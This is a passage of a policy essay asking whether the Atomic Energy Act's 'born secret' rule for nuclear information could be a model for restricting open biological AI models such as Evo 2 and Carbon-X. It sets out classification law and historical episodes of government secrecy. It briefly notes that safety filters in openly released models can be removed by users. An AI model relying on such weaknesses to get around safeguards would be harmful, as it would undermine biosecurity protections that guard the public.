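# Born-Secret Nuclear Information as a Precedent for Controlling Biological AI Models

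## Classified information, Restricted Data and biological AI

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Such information is called "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies even if no official has marked the document or knows it exists, and it covers private people working from library books as well as government physicists. Could Congress write a similar law for biology, making a dangerous AI model secret as soon as its training ended, whoever had trained it? Such a law would differ greatly from the way the government keeps most of its secrets. It would also apply to large files of numbers, which look little like a bomb design. University laboratories already give many of these files away.

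### Ordinary classification and the nuclear exception

Most official secrecy in the United States rests on executive orders, which presidents have issued and revised since 1951. The current one is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in December 2009. An official can classify information under this order only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority. The information must fall within one of the order's listed categories, which include weapons of mass destruction. The official must judge that disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or be the product of work by or for the government. The expected damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The order instructs officials to leave information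 unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, a guide to the rules on public access to government records.

Ownership is the condition that most limits the classification of biological AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, the classification system is meant to make it less likely that outsiders obtain government-held information and use it against the country. An earlier order, from 1995, wrote this limit into its definition of "information", which covered only knowledge that the government owned, controlled or helped produce. If a contractor trains a model for the Department of Defense, officials can classify the work from the start. If a professor trains the same model with a private foundation's money, officials can ask her not to publish, but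 they cannot classify her result under the order, however dangerous it is. Even government-owned secrets have incomplete legal protection, since Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a general law against disclosing classified information and prosecutors rely on narrower statutes such as the Espionage Act of 1917.

*AI "Born Secret"?*, a post by Zhang and Henderson for a Princeton University technology-policy centre, describes ordinary secrets as "born in the open", meaning that an official has to act to classify them. Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information controlled by the Atomic Energy Act, is instead secret from its creation until the government declassifies it, whether it comes from a government laboratory, a private firm or an undergraduate.

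### What a biological AI model is

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* uses a wider category, "biological tools", which also includes platforms for automating laboratory experiments.

A model of DNA is the simplest example of how such systems work. DNA can be written as a text in four letters. During training, the model receives a long stretch of that text and assigns a probability to each possible next letter. The training program compares these probabilities with the real letter and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, repeating the process trillions of times. A scientist can use the finished model in two ways. She can give it a human gene with a mutation and see how improbable the model rates the altered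 sequence, which is a clue to whether the mutation causes disease. She can also use it to extend a sequence letter by letter, producing DNA that may exist nowhere in nature.

A legislature could aim a secrecy law at a model's training data, its weights, its outputs or its open release. The training data are the sequences the model learns from. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets. They determine what the model does, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The outputs are the predictions and designs the model produces. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) defines open release as publishing the weights and accompanying code freely on the internet, usually under an open-source licence.

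Instead of releasing a model openly, a developer can keep it on its own servers, where it can refuse a request or close an account. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome 2, which predicts how changes in DNA affect particular types of human cell. CNN Chile's *AlphaGenome 2* (2026) reports that scientists doing non-commercial research access it through an online interface. Zhang and Henderson think the choice between hosting a model and releasing it could decide what a born-secret rule covers, at least for nuclear information. Perhaps only the offending outputs are secret if a company can filter what leaves its servers, but the weights themselves may be secret if anyone can download them and retrieve the information from them.

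General chatbots learn mostly from human writing, so their knowledge of biology is largely limited to what people have already written down. Hopkins writes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who might manage to make a known biological weapon, while some biological models could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping to design a pathogen that existing countermeasures would not stop. According to Halstead, testers check whether a chatbot will give a novice information that experts already know, but with a biological model they may have to find out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet. Confirming the answer could require hazardous laboratory work.

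### Evo 2 and what came after it

The best-known open model of DNA is Evo 2. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and scientists at several universities, including Stanford and Berkeley, and published it on 19 February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from over 128,000 genomes, according to Info Data's *Progettare genomi al 70% è molto per la scienza* (2026). The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and Hopkins puts the computation used to train it at 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. NVIDIA says the training used 2,048 of its H100 chips. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, which Brixi and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026, states that the parameters, the training code,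 the code for running the model and the dataset are all freely available.

The model's clearest design success is with bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. After the model was trained further on phage genomes, the team tested 285 designs and 16 worked, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year. A phage of this kind has just 11 genes. Info Data reported in July 2026 that Evo 2 could not yet write a complete genome that functions inside a living cell. The team had also excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people, from the training data. In the team's safety tests, the sequences that the model produced for the proteins of harmful viruses were "effectively random". Those are the project's own tests, though Hopkins notes that a biosecurity scholar at her centre, Jassi Pannu, supplied the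 safety evaluation.

In July 2026, Info Data still called Evo 2 the largest model of its kind, and no larger fully open model had displaced it. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) treats it as a key reference model for the field. Its closest rival in scale is the largest of the commercial EDEN models from Basecamp Research, a company that collects DNA from newly discovered species. Training that model took 1.95 × 10²⁴ operations on 1,008 chips, and *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* gives its size as 28 billion parameters.

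Elsewhere, models have mainly become more efficient. Evo 2 now has a 20-billion-parameter version that, according to the project's code repository, performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter version at twice the speed. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, has published an open family of models called Carbon. By the company's own measurements, the 3-billion-parameter version of Carbon performs as well as a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and processes DNA about 275 times as fast.

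In October 2026 Hugging Face and partners in China and Italy went further with Carbon-X, which combines features of biological models and chatbots. The team took an open chatbot model from the Chinese company Alibaba, taught it to read DNA in blocks of six letters and continued its training on genomes. According to Infobae's *Lanzan una IA gratuita que traduce el ADN a lenguaje cotidiano* (2026), users can paste in a sequence and ask about it in English, and the weights fit on a single graphics card. Carbon-X averaged 66.7% on five tests of DNA analysis, compared with 67.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a far larger closed model. Exame's *Hugging Face lança IA para conversar sobre DNA e analisar mutações* (2026) points out that the developers wrote two of the five tests, so the near-tie deserves some caution.

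Carbon-X still complicates any statute that must clearly separate biological models from general ones. In 2024, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lacked both scientific knowledge and programming skill, and he expected general-purpose AI to lower that barrier. A model that answers questions in plain English removes some of the need for programming skill, but doesn't reduce the need for laboratory skill.

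### Why a born-secret rule attracts attention

A handful of large companies make the most capable chatbots, so a regulator can list them, but the developers of biological models are more scattered. Moulange and colleagues describe developers all over the world, often in academic or start-up laboratories, whom a government would struggle to track and who could move abroad if one country's rules became too heavy. Halstead adds that openness is a professional norm in the biomedical sciences, where researchers publish their methods so that others can check them. Most of the leading biological tools were open source when he wrote.

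Biological AI models are also small. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 models of DNA, includes none above 7 billion parameters, and most have fewer than one billion. GPT-4, a 2023 chatbot that newer systems have long since surpassed, reportedly had about 1.8 trillion, some 45 times as many as Evo 2. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, required eight chips for four weeks, at a cost of about $10,000 in 2023. Training Evo 2 took roughly 6,000 times as much computation, so a rule covering only very large training runs would catch Evo 2 and miss RoseTTAFold. A 2023 federal executive order imposed a mild rule of this type, requiring developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Halstead counted three publicly known models above that threshold, and the government has since revoked the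 order.

By March 2026 users had downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, and the Arc Institute could not retrieve those copies. Zhang and Henderson write that once a model with nuclear secrets in its weights is released, "you can't take it back". Safeguards inside an open model offer limited protection because users can change the file. Moulange and colleagues mention an image generator whose safety filter anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. 杨 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face 开源 Carbon‑X* that the Carbon-X developers, who also kept viruses that infect eukaryotes out of their training data, warn that misuse through further training by others will need continuing assessment.

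Ordinary classification fits these facts badly because it requires an official who knows about the model and a government claim to the information. A privately funded university model may have neither until the file is already public. A born-secret rule would require neither and would place a duty of secrecy on the developer before the first upload. No such duty exists today for biological models, and the present administration has shown no wish to create anything like it. The executive order on advanced AI that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework concerned mainly with cyber capabilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (RTTNews, 2026)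 confirms that this exclusion covers publishing and releasing models. A born-secret regime would therefore have to come from Congress.

It is much clearer that biological AI models would be hard to control than that they are dangerous enough to justify a born-secret law. In 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone using a biological design tool to cause harm. Halstead thought that most such tools carry limited risk, and Hopkins wrote in 2025 that the number deserving a federal safety evaluation was "very small". A law would have to identify those few without restricting the rest. Some researchers would rather control the data. In 2026 they proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, a five-tier scheme that would restrict access to the most sensitive pathogen data and leave most models alone.

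A ban on releasing a model may also be a prior restraint, meaning a government order or rule that forbids speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American judges have long been very reluctant to accept such restraints. Whether a born-secret law for biology would be constitutional depends on whether data, code and weights count as speech, and on what the government would have to prove to suppress them. For the law to work, developers would have to be able to recognise a forbidden model, officials would have to be able to find one, and a ban in one country would have to make a difference even though scientists elsewhere can train something similar. Carbon-X illustrates how a ban could be constitutional but ineffective. An American court might uphold an order forbidding Hugging Face to release such a model, but its partners in China or Italy could post the same file the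 next day.

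## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret at creation

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it with the present one in 1954. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002), a chapter from a history of official secrecy, these are the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Neither Act uses the phrases "born secret" or "born classified", which officials and lawyers use for the combined effect of several provisions, some much clearer than others. Anyone who wanted to copy the scheme for biology would need to know which parts Congress wrote and which parts officials have read into the text.

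### The definition of Restricted Data

The scheme rests on the definition of Restricted Data in section 2014(y) of title 42 of the United States Code. The term covers "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the making of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, without which nobody can make a nuclear weapon. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 2162. The wording has been stable for seventy years. It appears in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) and, almost unchanged, in the Department of Energy's regulations of 2026.

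The Act's definition is much broader than the phrase "nuclear weapons secrets" suggests. It covers energy, so facts about how civilian power reactors work stay secret until an official releases them. It also has no threshold of danger, so a minor fact about the design of a bomb counts as "data concerning" design just as a crucial one does.

Congress wanted the law to be this broad. According to Quist, legislators saw atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable, and worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect any of them. In early 1946, while working on the bill, they learned of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. They had also tried and failed to separate basic science from technical know-how.

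### What the text provides and what officials infer

The automatic secrecy follows fairly directly from the Act's text, which has no step at which an official decides that a fact should be secret. Data that match the definition are Restricted Data, and Congress gave officials the power to remove data from that category. Quist writes that the government cannot make information Restricted Data and can only declassify it, but he concedes in a note that this is not strictly true, because the Department of Energy decides whether a given piece of information fits the definition.

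The 1946 bill made communicating Restricted Data a crime, and critics feared that officials might widen its scope. Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, answered that the arrangement protected the public because Congress had fixed the definition in law. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the Army, could remove information from the category but not add to it.

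The Act never describes Restricted Data as classified. But it does provide for declassifying the data, so it is safe to infer that they are classified until then.

Whether the Act covers private work depends more on interpretation. The definition lacks the ownership condition found in Executive Order 13526, so officials have read "all data" literally, to include data from any source. Another provision gives this reading some support. Congress told the Commission to remove certain information about other countries' atomic programmes from the category, which implies that foreign discoveries fall within it to begin with. But no provision explicitly states that a private citizen's own ideas are Restricted Data, and the drafters of 1946 do not seem to have foreseen that reading.

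In 1946 the point had little practical importance. As Quist explains, the government controlled the whole industry, from uranium mining to finished weapons, and owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country. Almost every new fact about atomic energy came from a secret government project. Other military technology relied mostly on work that private firms had done independently, and none of it became secret until officials decided to classify it. Biological AI is much more like that other technology than like the atomic programme of 1946.

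### Offences and injunctions

The main prohibition is in section 2274, since the definition itself forbids nothing. The section applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not, and communicates it to any other person. If the person intends to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation, the maximum penalty is life imprisonment. If the person only has reason to believe that the data will be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies. Under the 1946 Act, the intentional offence could carry the death penalty, which Congress removed in 1969.

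Section 2274 covers more than ordinary espionage. It can apply even when the foreign nation is not an enemy and the speaker has no contact with it. A magazine editor knows that foreign governments can buy magazines, so when the government sued *The Progressive* in 1979, a federal judge had to consider what "reason to believe" meant for a publisher.

The Act's criminal ban is narrower for private people than some summaries suggest. Quist writes that the Act prohibits communicating Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to receive it. Section 2277 comes close to such a general ban, but it applies to present and former government employees, contractors and licensees, and the penalty is a fine. Under section 2274, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. An outsider who mentions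 a secret fact to a neighbour, with no thought of any foreign country, has probably not committed that offence.

Section 2280 allows the government to act earlier. If a person has violated the Act or a regulation made under it, or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction ordering them to stop. An injunction against publishing is a prior restraint. The government can seek one before publication and has to convince a judge, to a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a jury needs to convict. Criminal trials usually happen after the information is out. This power would matter even more for biological AI models, since nobody can recall the copies once a model is released.

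### How information leaves the category

Section 2162 requires the Commission to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to declassify them. It also requires continuous review of the remaining Restricted Data and of the guides staff use to identify classified information. The Commission's authority over this information passed to a successor agency in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977.

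Restricted Data has no expiry date, so it stays secret indefinitely unless officials act. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2026), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that carries out the Act's secrecy provisions (usually called Part 1045), exempts documents containing Restricted Data from automatic declassification.

Information can leave the category without becoming public. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move data about the military use of weapons, such as where they are deployed, into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified, but military personnel can see it with ordinary military clearances, which is the purpose of the move. Before anyone can publish it, both departments must agree that publication would pose no "unreasonable risk", and if they disagree the president decides. Information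 about foreign nuclear programmes can move to the intelligence agencies in a similar way.

For decades officials believed that declassification was irreversible. The 1954 Act lets the Commission restrict information only where a law grants it that power, and lawyers concluded that data could not be restricted again once released. Some officials came to regret what their predecessors had released. Quist reports that declassified material helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected, and that India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress allowed the Department of Energy to control the spread of some unclassified information, including weapon design data it had earlier declassified. Since 1998 the department's rules have also allowed it to classify new information in a subject it had already declassified, unless the information has spread widely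 in public.

Congress has since also allowed officials to return data about the military use of weapons to the Restricted Data category. Section 2162 of the U.S. Code now permits this if the reasons for removing the data have diminished, the data would be better protected there and national security favours the change.

### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

Congress wrote the 1946 Act on the assumption that helping another country build reactors also helped it build bombs. By 1954 American companies wanted to sell nuclear power, and President Eisenhower had offered in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953 to share peaceful atomic technology with friendly nations. That year Congress kept the structure of the law but loosened the conditions for releasing information.

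| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons data covered | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| Materials data covered | Production of fissionable material | Production of special nuclear material |
| Energy data covered | Use of fissionable material to produce power | Use of special nuclear material to produce energy |
| Test for releasing data | Publication would not harm ("without adversely affecting") the common defense and security | Publication would pose no "undue risk" to the common defense and security |
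| Stated benefits of sharing information | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, public understanding |
| Review of existing secrets | From time to time | From time to time, with a continuous review |

Adding "design" may have changed little in practice, because data about a weapon's design usually concern its manufacture too. Congress chose the new phrase "special nuclear material" so that it could also cover fusion fuel, because the United States had begun research on controlled nuclear fusion.

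The new test for releasing data had larger consequences. Under the old test, an official who foresaw any harm to national defence had to keep the information secret. The new "undue risk" test allows the official to accept some risk for a benefit such as a reactor industry. Quist calls the old test severe and credits the 1954 changes, taken together, with the eventual release of much atomic energy information.

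The regime has therefore narrowed mostly because officials declassified information, while the definition has stayed nearly as broad as before. Part 1045 now lists 14 areas that officials should presume to be unclassified. They include basic science, from mathematics to biology, and civilian power reactors, but not uranium enrichment technology. It lists only six areas that officials should presume to be Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear materials. These presumptions are starting points and do not settle any particular case.

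### Who may classify privately generated information

The Department of Energy published general regulations on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data in 1998, which neither it nor its predecessors had done before. These regulations included a safeguard for people outside government. In the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy had to decide "personally and in writing" that privately generated information was Restricted Data, and could not delegate the decision. The department then had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A lower official, the director of the Office of Classification, decides whether information that arises inside government programmes is Restricted Data.

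The department rewrote Part 1045 in 2018, and the word "personally" has since disappeared. This probably makes little practical difference, because the text in force in July 2026 still requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary and forbids delegation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* (2026) had the same rule on 10 August. The notice in the Federal Register need not reveal any details, and it must protect the interests of the private party as well as national security. The first use of the power, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes.

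This safeguard is hard to reconcile with the idea that information is secret from birth. If the Act already makes a private discovery Restricted Data, the Secretary appears to have nothing left to decide. One possible reading is that the signature recognises a status the information has always had. The regulation's definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations give this reading some support, because new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Office of Classification has ruled on it. On the other reading, private information stays free until the Secretary signs, and the department has in effect given up the born-secret doctrine for outsiders. The text of the rule favours this second reading, since it provides that the department "may" classify private information and may do so only in this way.

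The statute favours the stricter view. Its definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed under section 2162, and a regulation cannot add an exception that Congress left out. Quist raised the same objection to another passage in the 1998 regulations, which directed officials not to classify information if there was "significant doubt" about the need to do so. He thought it misdescribed the law, because the Act itself classifies the information and officials can only decide whether the information fits the definition. He also doubted whether the Act allowed officials that much discretion.

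The department has kept the passage and added further limits. Under the present Part 1045, new information is classified only if it fits the statutory definition and its release is reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The director must consider whether knowledgeable people already find the information obvious, whether it would help terrorists or foreign weapons programmes, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or the economy. Officials may not use the category to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Congress's definition contains none of these limits. In practice, the American system has become more like ordinary classification, in which an official weighs the likely harm, but the broad statutory rule remains in force.

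A limit that exists only in a regulation can also disappear without action by Congress. On 29 May 2026 the department issued a rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have made Part 1045 expire in July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the rule after receiving adverse comments, but Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) points out that a companion proposal with the same aim could still lead to expiry dates. If Part 1045 lapsed, private researchers would lose its protection while the statutory definition remained in force.

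### The "reasonable potential" rule

The department made a different kind of concession for research on separating isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. Natural uranium is mostly an isotope that cannot by itself sustain a bomb's chain reaction, so anyone who wants a uranium weapon has to concentrate the rarer isotope, uranium-235. Methods of doing this produce special nuclear material, so a graduate student's first rough idea for a new method would be Restricted Data under the statutory definition.

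In practice, officials have allowed such research to start in the open. Under rules the Atomic Energy Commission announced in 1967 and 1972, research on any method other than the established ones, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, is unclassified until it shows "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material". Quist, who described this as current procedure in 2002, jokes that the information is classified at "adolescence" instead of at birth. The rule does not appear in the present provisions of Part 1045 on deciding what counts as Restricted Data.

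A rule like this for biological AI would leave most research alone until somebody had evidence of a dangerous capability, which avoids the absurdity of making every model of DNA secret on the day its training begins. But it requires someone to notice when the threshold has been crossed. The researchers are best placed to notice, though they have good reasons to believe that their work is still permitted. They may also have published the early stages already, and a competent reader abroad can continue from there. A laser laboratory has to build and run equipment to find out whether its method works at a useful scale, which gives everyone some warning, whereas a model's developers may learn what it can do only after they have released it.

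### An engineer with a shelf of textbooks

Suppose an engineer who designs industrial equipment becomes curious about nuclear weapons. She has never worked for the government and holds no security clearance. She reads published textbooks, does the calculations herself and arrives at a design principle that government laboratories have kept secret for decades. This is re-derivation, which means working out secret information without access to the secret source.

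On the strict reading of the Act, the law applies as soon as she has worked out the principle, even if no official knows she exists. Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge, separately from the medium that holds them, so burning her notebook would not change the status of what she knows. Her work could still be classified even though every textbook on her shelf is public, because the Code of Federal Regulations allows officials to classify a statement that combines unclassified facts in a particular way.

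On the more lenient reading, she is free until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a determination. Even on that reading, her position is uncertain, because the rule on private information covers information that the government does not own, produce or control, and a government laboratory produced the same principle long ago. The department could argue that she has found one of its existing secrets, which needs no new signature. The regulation does not expressly address a second, independent discovery.

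It is also unclear whether she may keep her notes. The Act does not forbid generating Restricted Data, and section 2274 punishes communicating it, so she commits no crime under that section by leaving the notebook in a drawer. But the government's rules allow access only to people with a clearance and a need to know. Quist accepts the odd result that a person could generate Restricted Data and then lose the right to possess it.

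She can safely discuss the principle only with people who are authorised to receive it, and she is unlikely to know any. If she wants to publish, Part 1045 requires her to send the manuscript to the Department of Energy first, as it does anyone who generates material that "potentially" contains Restricted Data and intends to release it. The sanctions in Part 1045 for skipping the review are mostly administrative, such as a reprimand or dismissal, and mean little to someone with no government job. The government could still ask a court to stop her under section 2280. She may also have no way of knowing that her principle is secret. The guides that list what is classified are not written for the public, and government staff who recognise the principle in published work may not confirm that it is correct or classified.

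If she posts her work on the internet and the government prosecutes her under section 2274, it must prove that the principle fits the definition of Restricted Data, that no one has declassified it, and that she communicated it or tried to. It must also prove that she intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that her disclosure would do either. It does not have to prove that she took anything from a secret source, because section 2274 applies however she got the information.

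Her use of textbooks could still help her on the question of what she had reason to believe. She could argue that any foreign engineer with the same books could do the same work, and that she therefore gave nobody an advantage. Prosecutors would reply that she saved foreign engineers the effort and showed them which of many possible approaches was right. If she had written to a friend that the principle was probably secret, their case would be much stronger.

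The principle could stop being secret in several ways. The director of the Office of Classification might conclude that it falls outside the definition or that the need for secrecy is in significant doubt. The department might also declassify it, either on request or while reviewing its guides, which it must do at least every five years. Any member of the public can propose a declassification by describing the information in writing. The engineer cannot use the more formal challenge process, which has deadlines and appeals, because it is open only to people with authorised access. She also cannot appeal a refusal to the interagency panel for ordinary classified information, which has no authority over Restricted Data.

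She would not automatically be free to publish if someone else did so first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure, although the department must consider declassifying it if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. She could therefore find her principle correctly explained on a foreign website and still not be sure that she could lawfully publish her own notes.

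## How the government has applied the doctrine to private work

Since 1945, several real people have been in a position similar to that of the imaginary engineer with her textbooks. Officials usually asked them to stop work or cut a few passages, and they usually agreed. *The Progressive* case of 1979 was the only dispute in which the government went to court against private people who refused. The other episodes produced no rulings, so the evidence about them comes from letters, memoirs and agency files.

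Prosecuting insiders for leaking secrets does not establish whether the government can silence an outsider who works out the same information independently. People with security clearances have promised to keep secrets, and prosecutors can use the Espionage Act against them whether or not any information is born secret. The 1951 espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, for example, concerned secrets that a soldier at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, had passed to the Soviet Union. Many of the private episodes fall between the insider and outsider cases, because the people involved had once done secret government work.

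### Nine scientists in Philadelphia

The clearest example of re-derivation began in the autumn of 1945, before Congress had passed any law on the subject, when nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out how the atomic bomb functioned. They had spent the war on radar and had no connection with the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, so they had made no promise of secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how they gave a series of seminars based on pre-war papers and the government's own published history of the project, then turned their notes into a book. They hoped to prove that scientific secrecy was futile. They included a chapter on implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, without knowing that officials treated even the word as secret.

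Their publisher, McGraw-Hill, sent the manuscript to two reviewers, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors denounced censorship at a press conference but agreed to let the department read the book. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised officials to make no comment on it. He argued that any request for specific cuts would reveal which of the authors' ideas were correct. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, nevertheless insisted that the section on bomb design be removed. His staff offered the authors a letter of approval if they dropped the section. If they kept it, McGraw-Hill would receive a letter objecting to publication. The authors agreed to drop it.

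Groves had no statute to rely on, since the Atomic Energy Act took effect only in January 1947. He relied on the publisher's caution and perhaps on the authors' wish to clear their names. The official who negotiated with them had accused them of using secret reports, and Groves declined their request for a letter stating that they were under no suspicion. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, later suggested that the authors could have tested their guesses by talking with former Los Alamos physicists, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no evidence that they did so. Anyone accused of this would find it hard to prove that an idea was her own.

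The government declassified implosion in 1951, partly so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against the Rosenbergs. By then the Soviet Union had long since mastered the technique.

### Hans Bethe and *Scientific American*

In 1950 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote an article for *Scientific American* urging the country to reconsider President Truman's decision to build a hydrogen bomb. He circulated a draft among colleagues, and a copy reached the Atomic Energy Commission.

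The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in Scientific American, recounts that the Commission sent a telegram forbidding publication after the magazine had printed part of the issue. Gerard Piel, who ran the magazine, asked which passages were at fault. The Commission replied that any details could compromise national security, which was Bradbury's problem again. After a closed meeting, the Commission agreed to let the article appear with some cuts. These came to several sentences, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*.

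On 20 March 1950 a Commission agent named Alvin Ryan oversaw the burning of 3,000 printed copies and the melting of four printing plates, according to another article in Scientific American. According to McCoy, the magazine's business partner, Donald Miller, suggested the fire because someone might have pieced shredded pages back together. The accounts differ on how much choice the magazine had. Quist writes that it complied with a request, while the magazine's later article says the agent "seized" the copies. None of these accounts mentions a court order.

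The cuts probably didn't protect much. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reports Piel's claim that the deleted statements included information already in print. The Commission had also ordered its own scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. It may have taken both steps because foreign readers might ignore a journalist's speculation but take the same sentence from Bethe as confirmation.

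Piel worried that someone at the Commission would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for communists in public life, so he gave the story to the *New York Times* himself. The newspaper ran it on the front page on 1 April. By removing a few sentences from a magazine with a circulation of about 100,000, the Commission had drawn national attention to them.

### The centrifuge companies

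For most of the 1950s, the private firms with access to nuclear secrets were the Commission's contractors, and their contracts required them to keep those secrets, so the Commission did not have to decide whether the Act covered purely private discoveries. A 1980 U.S. congressional committee report describes how that question arose and why the government never fully answered it.

In 1960 several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Officials feared that centrifuges would let other countries make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission already issued access permits, which let a company see Restricted Data if it followed security rules. In April 1961 it extended the permit terms to private centrifuge research, "irrespective of whether" the company wanted any of the government's secrets.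 Even a company working without government data would have to give the Commission its technical data and license its inventions to the government. The rule implied that private centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data, but the Commission avoided saying so openly.

Quist records that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies that held permits to end their centrifuge research, and all four complied. They could not easily refuse, because the Commission controlled their permits and a company that hoped to sell enriched uranium would need the government's approval at every later stage.

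The policy was less successful abroad. The four American companies that complied had no control over research in Europe. According to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, American officials had tried since the 1950s to deny the centrifuge to any country that wanted it, and from 1960 they had an understanding on secrecy with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan still stole the technology, and it spread to Iran and North Korea.

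### The regulation that never appeared

The Commission's lawyers had known since 1947 that their authority over private discoveries was uncertain. That year the Attorney General told them there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant the Act to cover work done outside the government. He also admitted that applying it to private activities raised difficulties, and suggested that Congress might add "whatever the source or origin" to the definition. The Commission passed his letter to the responsible congressional committee, which took no action.

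By 1963 the Commission's classification staff wanted a clear rule. Some companies were developing equipment for commercial use that could also produce bomb material, and many of their engineers had earlier worked on secret projects. In 1964 the staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, under which anyone who generated Restricted Data privately would need a permit to share it. The draft stated that the Act applied even to people who had never taken part in government atomic work.

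In June 1965 Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, said the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered private data or authorised the rule. The Commission's expert, Franklin Parks, conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit", though he thought Barrett had overlooked the circumstances in which Congress wrote the 1946 Act. After a long memorandum from Parks and a series of meetings, the department agreed to accept the regulation if the Commission removed its specific references to criminal penalties.

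When the Commission published a draft rule in 1967, the New York City Bar Association objected that neither the Act nor the hearings that preceded it dealt with people who had no access to government information. The lawyers revised the draft twice more, but the commissioners were still unpersuaded. In January 1969 they sent the legal questions to outside experts, and the Commission never issued the rule.

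This history weakens the claim that the Act plainly covers private re-derivation, because the officials who enforced it had every reason to read it broadly and still failed for years to settle whether it did. The Department of Energy was later less hesitant. According to the U.S. Congress report, it told the House subcommittee in June 1980 that the born-classified concept was as vital as it had been after the Second World War.

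### KMS Industries and laser fusion

While Part 26 was stalled, a small Michigan company presented the Commission with exactly the problem Part 26 was meant to solve. Laser fusion uses lasers to compress a pellet of fuel until atomic nuclei join and release energy. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), an account of a talk by Wellerstein, reports that the physicist Keith Brueckner believed he had found a way to generate electricity with laser fusion. The Commission showed no interest when he first raised the subject. He then took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a former physics professor who ran KMS Industries.

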